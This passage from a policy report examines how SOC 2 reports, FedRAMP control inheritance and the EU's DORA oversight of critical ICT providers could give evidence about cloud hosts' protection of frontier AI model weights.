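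When an AI developer inspects its cloud provider, the results usually stay with the two companies. The developer's SOC 2 auditor can confirm that the developer used its inspection rights as part of monitoring its suppliers under CC9.2. Outsiders mostly can't tell which developers have these rights, because hosting contracts are rarely public. Karnofsky may have been relying on this kind of evidence when he said he had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against staff at its partners.

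According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, in the AICPA's separate cybersecurity examination management is responsible for all controls, whoever performs them, and the resulting report is suitable for general use. A developer could therefore publish a report that addressed its cloud providers' controls.

### FedRAMP and inherited controls

FedRAMP is the US government's program for assessing the cloud services that federal agencies use. When a company builds its service on AWS, it can inherit some controls from AWS, so its assessor doesn't have to examine AWS's data centers again. Elevate Consult's *AWS FedRAMP Inheritance* describes this reuse as FedRAMP's central value.

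FedRAMP (2026) introduced new rules on 24 June, with certification classes from A to D. Class C involves at least 322 controls and Class D at least 409, according to Knox Systems' *Automated Control Inheritance in FedRAMP*. For each control, someone must determine whether the company inherits it, shares it with its supplier or operates it alone.

Inheritance is similar to a carve-out in that nobody visits the host's buildings for the developer's assessment. But the developer and a certified host work from the same government catalog of numbered controls, so matching their responsibilities is much easier than comparing a one-sentence CSOC with a 185-page report. A control that each company leaves to the other should also be easier to spot.

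FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) also requires a company to document how it uses each relevant third-party resource, why it needs it, and how it reduces the risk. Schellman, which also assesses companies for FedRAMP, says services without their own certification need a justification and compensating controls. A developer that ran a government service on GPUs from an uncertified cloud company would therefore have to explain that choice.

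FedRAMP's certification classes differ greatly in their value as evidence. For Class A, a company can rely on a SOC 2 type 2 report from the past 12 months, so the certification may rest partly on the same opinion that carved out the cloud provider's controls. FedRAMP asks for further information and warns that "just saying 'see SOC 2 report' is not particularly helpful".

FedRAMP Classes B to D require a recent independent assessment. On FedRAMP's newer path, 20x, a Class C company must also check each of a set of security indicators by at least two automated methods and supply six months of results. Class D requires at least four methods and 18 months of results. These checks could reveal a bad setting long before the next annual audit.

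However, FedRAMP defines its scope by federal customers' data. A server that answers an agency's questions handles that data, so it is in scope and its controls protect the weights too. Altering the weights could corrupt the agency's answers, which is another reason to cover the model files. But a thief could copy the weights without touching any federal data, and a cluster that trains the next model could fall outside the scope.

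Companies can already apply under the new rules. Those with an existing certification must comply by their first independent assessment after 1 January 2027.

### EU oversight of critical suppliers

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, also lets EU financial supervisors examine some technology companies directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, on 18 November 2025. The list, which PwC Legal reproduces, also includes the data center operators Equinix and InterXion, so supervisors can examine some of the companies whose data centers cloud providers may depend on.

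Under DORA, the lead overseer can demand information from providers, inspect them and make recommendations, and the law provides for penalties in some circumstances, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The providers pay fees for this oversight, but unlike the management of a company seeking a SOC 2 report, they don't choose the examiner or decide which controls it looks at. DORA oversight could therefore be much better than a SOC 2 examination at finding problems that a provider would prefer to leave out of scope.

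The oversight is still new. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the authorities had set up joint examination teams by the end of 2025 and drafted plans for 2026. In mid-2026, PwC Legal wrote that the authorities had taken no enforcement action against a designated provider and that the real test would come when they issued recommendations.

Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) reports that the supervisors' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Amazon's entry, for example, is Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl, but many of the machines that hold frontier models are in the United States.

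DORA's purpose is to keep financial services running. A theft of model weights doesn't interrupt any service, so it is a less obvious concern for DORA's supervisors than an outage that stops payments. Their examinations might still improve the protection of weights, for example if an examiner found that too many engineers could log in to servers. But the supervisors don't routinely publish their findings, so a researcher may know that they examined AWS without learning anything about its controls.

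OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. Business Quarter reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the authorities have set no timetable. If the authorities designated a developer, they could ask it directly how it supervises its hosts. CoreWeave and Fluidstack aren't on the list either, so the supervisors might have to work through the developer for weights on those companies' machines.
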